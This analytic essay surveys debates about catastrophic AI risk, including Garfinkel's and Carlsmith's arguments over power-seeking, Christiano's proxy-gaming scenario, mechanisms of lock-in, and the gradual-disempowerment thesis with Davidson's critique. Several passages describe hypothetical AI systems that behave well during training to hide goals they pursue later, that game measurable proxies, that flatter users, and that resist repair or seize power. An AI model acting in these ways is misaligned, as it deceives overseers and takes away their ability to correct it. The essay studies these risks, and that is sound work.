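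Garfinkel called the third premise the most important disagreement. He accepted the instrumental convergence thesis as usually stated, but not that a trained system with some flaw in its behaviour would usually seek power. If developers penalise a system for anything close to violence and for walking through the only fire exit in the training environment, the finished system might walk through other fire exits but still never hurt anyone. He added that it is easy to make trousers explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no ordinary way of making trousers produces that result. He thought it an open question whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like exploding trousers or a plane crash, which engineers have to work hard to prevent.

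Carlsmith agreed that it might be fairly easy to train systems not to grab power, even if the systems' goals were otherwise imperfect, and called this one of his main sources of optimism. He was unsure whether such training would keep working as the systems became more capable.

The review also gives a fuller reason to expect people to notice such systems early. Garfinkel argued that because training changes a policy in small steps, a system would have to pass through incompetent attempts at conquest to get from cleaning houses to conquering the world, and the people giving feedback would punish those attempts. But he acknowledged that a system that plans can try out actions in an internal simulation, and if nobody can read the simulation, the bad attempts may go unseen. He was unsure how much danger this added, but had some sympathy for the idea that it was substantial.

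Carlsmith's worry is a more detailed version of Christiano's point about scoring well. Training might give a science AI a goal such as learning as much as possible. Once the AI understands its situation, it concludes that behaving well is the best way to be free to pursue that goal later, and from then on its trainers see only good behaviour. Carlsmith admitted that this is "a pretty specific kind of story", but said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen. Garfinkel's forecast is more likely to be right if systems start lying before they are good at it, and less likely if they learn to plan in private first.

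Another of Carlsmith's reviewers trusted competition to keep misaligned systems in check. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) compared them with China and Amazon, which are powerful and have their own aims but are restrained by rivals and institutions. Carlsmith answered that humans also compete with one another, and that this has not given chimpanzees any power. He added that AI systems would not have to conspire, because if nobody knows how to build a safe one, every one that gets built will be unsafe. Garfinkel had already taken much the same view, writing that he would not count on badly misaligned systems to balance each other out, just as endangered gorillas should not count on warring human communities to do so. His optimism therefore rests on people noticing faults and fixing them.

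Garfinkel thought the report was much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, and said it reassured him that progress in these debates is possible. But his fellow reviewers still disagreed about the total risk, which David Thorstad put at 0.00002 per cent and Nate Soares put above 77 per cent.

### Whether developers would hold back

In the 2020 interview, Garfinkel said that after seeing systems repeatedly fail in confusing ways, people "presumably or hopefully won't plough ahead". By the time he reviewed Carlsmith's report, he was less sure. He told Open Philanthropy that the report's discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his mind most. They might do so because the benefits could be very large if the system happens to behave, because rivals may be about to deploy their own, or because they may underestimate how well a dangerous system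 can imitate a safe one.

The number of developers also matters. If ten developers decide independently whether to use a risky system, and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is only about 35 per cent. This is the same calculation as the one for catching liars. Having more AI systems, controlled by more people, raises the chance that someone sees a warning but also the chance that someone ignores it.

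Even a disaster might not prompt people to stop power-seeking systems in time. In the table, Garfinkel gives a 30 per cent chance that power-seeking disempowers humanity once it has done about a trillion dollars of damage, and Carlsmith gives 40. Garfinkel found it hard to judge the damage and the disempowerment separately, so his estimate is rough, but the two men differ much less here than about whether dangerous systems get built. One reason for pessimism in Carlsmith's report is that people may fix the failure they have just seen without preventing failures in the next generation of systems. Carlsmith told Aschenbrenner that few systems might be both frightening enough to cause a worldwide halt and too weak to disempower humanity.

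Garfinkel returned to the subject in his 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, saying that companies do release products before they are ready. His example was Microsoft, which had hurried out a chatbot for its search engine Bing, and Alphabet, which sped up its own because it feared for Google's dominance in search. Both chatbots often made things up, and he thought releasing them so soon was probably bad for society. The companies went ahead despite a known fault, though the fault was unreliability and the harm was modest.

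Garfinkel did not think companies would do the same if they saw a 50 per cent chance that everyone would die. He reasoned that their managers are mostly not sociopaths, that they talk to governments, and that two firms in the same country could ask for a rule stopping them both. He thought restraint would be harder for rival states, which have no higher authority to enforce such a rule. He found it much easier to imagine a company dismissing a speculative 0.25 per cent chance of a substantial catastrophe.

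Small risks like that add up. If a hundred releases each carried an independent 0.25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 22 per cent. Garfinkel's reasons for expecting restraint are strongest when the danger is obvious to everyone, but in Christiano's scenario developers are more likely to face a small, disputed risk, because the systems look safe and earlier failures seem to have been fixed.

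## Whether humans could lose influence gradually and permanently

In the proxy-gaming half of Christiano's essay, people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that score well on every available measure, and eventually can't take those decisions back. This could happen even if the systems don't hide their goals. Garfinkel expected people to notice faults and fix them, so his disagreement with Christiano here depends on what would prevent them from doing so.

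### From measurable goals to lost control

Christiano bases his claim that machine learning helps most with measurable goals on how machine learning works. In a reply to a comment on his essay, he described it as either trying many things and doing more of what works, or considering many things and doing whichever one it predicts will work. Both methods need a way to score results.

The harder people pursue a score, the less it tends to reflect the goal behind it. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, gives the example of CompStat, a system that police departments in the United States use to track crime and police activity. The results affect officers' pay and promotion. One year, New York's reported crime was down 80 per cent, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. These figures are rough, because Clarke took them from a podcast.

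People can correct the measure, for example by auditing crime reports, until the facts become too complicated for them to judge. Christiano imagines, for example, developers training AI systems to act in ways that lead to videos people rate as acceptable. The videos still look fine after things have gone badly wrong, and the facts that would reveal the problem are beyond human comprehension. In the final step, millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal, resist large attempts at repair.

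Tobias Baumann objected that people and organisations already pursue what is easy to measure, and asked why AI should make this worse. He thought AI's difficulty with goals that are hard to measure was a limit of current methods, which more general AI could overcome. Christiano agreed that AI wouldn't necessarily have this difficulty, and said he was describing what was most likely to go wrong. Jan Kulveit suggested that human values might themselves be a complex combination of easily measured goals, in which case proxies could come to represent them quite well. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the problem already existed.

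Carl Shulman doubted the final step because a long period of partial control seemed unstable to him. If people had fairly well aligned AI, he expected them to use it immediately to build better aligned AI and to undo damage such as Facebook's maximisation of clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo such things, he expected them to go on to lose nearly all control. Another commenter questioned the first possibility, because partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong target when people ask them to improve alignment. People would therefore have to check the systems' work, and if they could do that, supervising AI would have been fairly easy all along.

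Christiano conceded that the first half of his essay was misleading about timing. He expected people's ability to steer society to decline quickly, and guessed that a robot takeover might follow within about a year of things going badly wrong. He had focused on this short period because he thought it contained the last chances to prevent disaster. A year is much shorter than the several years of training runs over which Garfinkel expected developers to notice faults.

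### What could make the loss permanent

Christiano's essay says little about lock-in, the point after which people can no longer reverse a bad situation. Clarke, who later co-wrote the 2021 survey of researchers, proposed five mechanisms for it. A later commenter argued that none of them would cause an existential catastrophe unless AI systems sought power.

| Mechanism | Clarke's illustration | The commenter's answer |
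|---|---|---|
| Competition: anyone who gives up AI falls behind | Companies keep burning fossil fuels because rivals do | This problem exists now and need not get worse over centuries |
| Regulatory capture: people who profit from AI block limits on it | Facebook's lobbying against new rules in 2019 | The fault lies with the companies' values, not with misaligned AI |
| Ambiguity: the measures all look good, so critics have little to point to | Disputes about whether capitalism is good in the long run | This problem also exists now and need not get worse |
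| Dependency: people lose skills and cannot run society without AI | Giving up electricity | People can depend on AI and still correct its faults |
| Opposition: AI systems resist changes that would lower their scores | AI dividing the attention of its opponents | This is a form of power-seeking |

The commenter gave YouTube as an example of correcting a fault. Its recommendation system at first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback. The example shows that a company can repair a product many people depend on. It is weaker evidence that a company can repair a fault it cannot see, which is the kind Christiano worries about.

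Clarke's main historical analogy is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. British traders offered guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, so each tribe had reason to trade even though selling land weakened the Māori as a whole. Most early contact was peaceful, and trade at first made the Māori better off. About 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more settlers. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought wars. By 1872 the British had a large influence over the country's future.

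Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought this was quite similar to how he would expect Christiano's scenario to unfold. But the last stage depended on settlers who wanted the land for themselves, which supports the commenter's view that lock-in requires someone who seeks power.

Clarke's example of farming is better evidence that competition and dependency can be enough. Farming communities outgrew and displaced foragers, and their descendants could not easily go back, because there were too many of them to feed by foraging and they had probably lost some of the skills. Clarke thinks farming arguably made life worse on average for thousands of years. But farmers still ran the farms, so although the example shows how people can get stuck with a technology, it doesn't show how they might lose control to one.

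Christiano later largely agreed with the commenter. He wrote that misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem gets locked in, and that without it, chasing proxies is more like a missed opportunity, comparable to a failing education system. If he is right about lock-in, Garfinkel's doubt that flawed training would usually produce power-seeking systems also weakens the half of the essay about proxy gaming.

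Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described a more economic route in 2021. Companies automate their work to move faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals are faster too. Eventually they form a "production web" that can supply itself. The companies have no commercial reason to protect people, and people can't agree on when to slow down or stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) quotes a later estimate of Critch's, an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. The top of Garfinkel's range for AI catastrophes of every kind is 1 per cent.

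### Losing influence without power-seeking AI

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI system tries to take it. They say economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they have depended on human work and thought. People also steer these systems deliberately, through voting and consumer choice, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence has mattered more. People rarely notice its effects because they have never lived without it.

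People can buy coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. Labour has received around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of output. If AI does the work more cheaply, money stops going mainly to workers. Companies that insist on close human oversight fall behind those that don't. People might remain rich while making a smaller share of economic decisions, or AI systems might outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

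Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. An ideology that AI systems can spread among themselves would not have that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example that began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

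States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments funded by oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments funded by AI profits to behave similarly. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. Christiano imagines automated forces that ignore their commanders, but in Kulveit and colleagues' account, forces that always obey are also dangerous.

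The authors argue that if a healthy state repaired a failing economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, it would make another problem worse, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Companies made rich by AI would also have more money for lobbying and shaping public opinion. Losses of influence in one area therefore make losses in the others more likely.

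Unlike in Christiano's account, humans could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Better intent alignment would not be enough, because the problem comes from what companies, governments and individuals have reason to ask for. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, restricting AI ownership of assets, taxing AI revenue and strengthening democratic institutions. They regard restrictions mostly as stopgaps, since people have more reason to evade a rule the more burdensome it is, and countries that accept the burden may fall behind those that don't.

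### Why people with loyal AI advisers might let it happen

Tom Davidson, who had earlier studied the principal-agent literature with Carlier, examined the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He thought the most convincing versions of its scenario either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few people in control.

Garfinkel also objects on economic grounds that humanity's share of income need not fall if wages disappear. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. If automation raises output to 1,000 and eliminates wages, the owners receive all 1,000. People as a group still receive all the income, although those who owned nothing lose their wages and are left with none. Davidson noted that even if AI systems earned something, governments could tax it heavily.

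He also found it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power if alignment were solved. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would be few enough to make a deal with each other. He guessed that all humans losing power despite aligned AI was about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

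Kulveit replied that someone can keep formal power after losing real power. Officials in Britain still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King no longer sets the taxes or decides how to spend them. An AI system working for a government might likewise serve the institution and leave the person at its head with little to do but approve its decisions. If it served a president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expected both citizens and the rest of the state to fight that.

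Davidson asked why the leaders would not see this coming and change the AI's goals. Another participant pointed out that British kings lost power by force. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later overthrew James II, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. On that reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent takeover, after which a few monarchs gave up power out of prudence.

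They also disagreed about culture. Davidson thought that people would keep control of it as long as they had the money to choose what to consume, and that those who consumed harmful material would visibly do badly and lose status. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. His example was anonymous social media accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though the people running them have almost no money. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture, so they would still control how it influenced their preferences.

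Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that people with aligned and capable AI would fail to seek its advice or take that advice seriously. But leaders have ignored good advice before. One commenter observed that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have told him that price controls would hurt Venezuela. People can also choose advisers that flatter them. And people who know about a danger can still disagree about who should make the sacrifices needed to avoid it.

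Ignoring the future might cost people much of their influence without costing them all of it. In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter quoted an example from Christiano in which misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control 99. The AI spends everything on influencing the long-run future, while humans spend a tenth of what they have:

AI share of long-run influence = 1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9 per cent

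Christiano treated this as a one-time loss. The rents in the earlier calculation of wealth shares caused a larger loss because AI systems collected them in every period.

Another critic in that discussion asked for a concrete story of how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed the starving instead of building gold statues for AI gods. A co-author of the paper replied that, of the safeguards the critic had listed, he expected the refusal to give AI systems strong property rights to break down first. The earlier calculation depended on the same condition.

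Davidson tried to construct the missing story and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several power blocs, and many people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. People who insist on the truth use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Some people come to believe that AI systems deserve to pursue their own aims, even worthless ones. The story still requires AI to be somewhat misaligned, and Davidson doubted that this would last. Like Shulman, he expected people to use capable AI systems to work on alignment, which would either improve it steadily or fail because the systems were worse than they seemed.

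The critics have the stronger argument about whether everyone would lose power, since nobody has explained convincingly why the last few powerful people would give it up. They have much less to say against the claim that most people would lose power, which Davidson largely accepts. The difference might not matter much to most people, but it affects what to do. Laws against concentrated power would help if a few people kept power, while better alignment would help if everyone stood to lose it.

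Davidson also argued for leaving much of the work until later. A gradual loss would give people time to study it as it happened, perhaps with the help of powerful AI, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no chance to respond. This supports Garfinkel's reluctance to have many people change careers at once, unless dependence on AI has made the problem too hard to fix by the time people understand it.

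### Models and evidence

Most of this debate still rests on argument and historical analogy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual loss of control as a flowchart in which capable AI spreads, displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. It makes the assumed causes easier to see but does not estimate how likely any step is.

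Kulveit and colleagues cite the steady share of income that goes to workers, and changes in that share could test the economic part of their account. A lasting fall would be an early sign that this part was happening, though it would not show that AI systems, rather than a few rich people, were gaining control. The share's stability over a century is little evidence either way, because earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left people others to move into.

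In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He reads Kulveit and colleagues as describing feedback that only makes matters worse, with society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise, resist and change course, sometimes before the technology arrives. He also criticises a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI improves itself without interruption, for assuming that limited resources are the only outside interference.

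His objection is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but resistance doesn't always succeed. Strikes work because employers need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that this need would disappear. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early, while people still have work to withhold. Jedlička doesn't predict a safe outcome either, and thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

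### Garfinkel on competition and democracy

Garfinkel thought that if AI progress is gradual, political instability and any lasting bad outcomes that follow from it matter more relative to alignment failures. Several years of trial and error may help developers correct a faulty system, but will not stop the groups that use it from competing.

In the July 2020 question session, Garfinkel made much the same point about farming as Clarke. He thought its spread was close to inevitable, even though some evidence suggests that people often preferred to hunt and gather. He also doubted that anyone at the time could have done much to steer it.

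He thought AI might differ in two ways. One political community might become powerful enough to end the competition, and values and institutions might last longer once AI does most of the work of running society. He found it plausible that humans would eventually step "almost completely out of the loop". A group that had shaped the AI systems by then might have enormous influence over the long-run future. He also said that making the future better is probably more important than preventing extinction, leaving aside how easy each is to affect. By that standard, losing the ability to steer the world could be a very great loss even if people lived comfortably.

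In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), Garfinkel applied similar reasoning to government four years before Kulveit and colleagues did. Industrialisation may have helped democracy spread, and automation could reverse this by making labour less valuable. Elites would then have less reason to accept democracy, while demands for radical redistribution would grow. He thought it more likely than not that dictatorship would again become the normal form of government.

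None of this requires misaligned AI, and humans are the ones who gain power, as in Davidson's version. Garfinkel's forecast is far more pessimistic than his estimate of a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century. The two are consistent only if he expected most such dictatorships to arrive after that century, or to leave humanity a reasonable chance of recovering.
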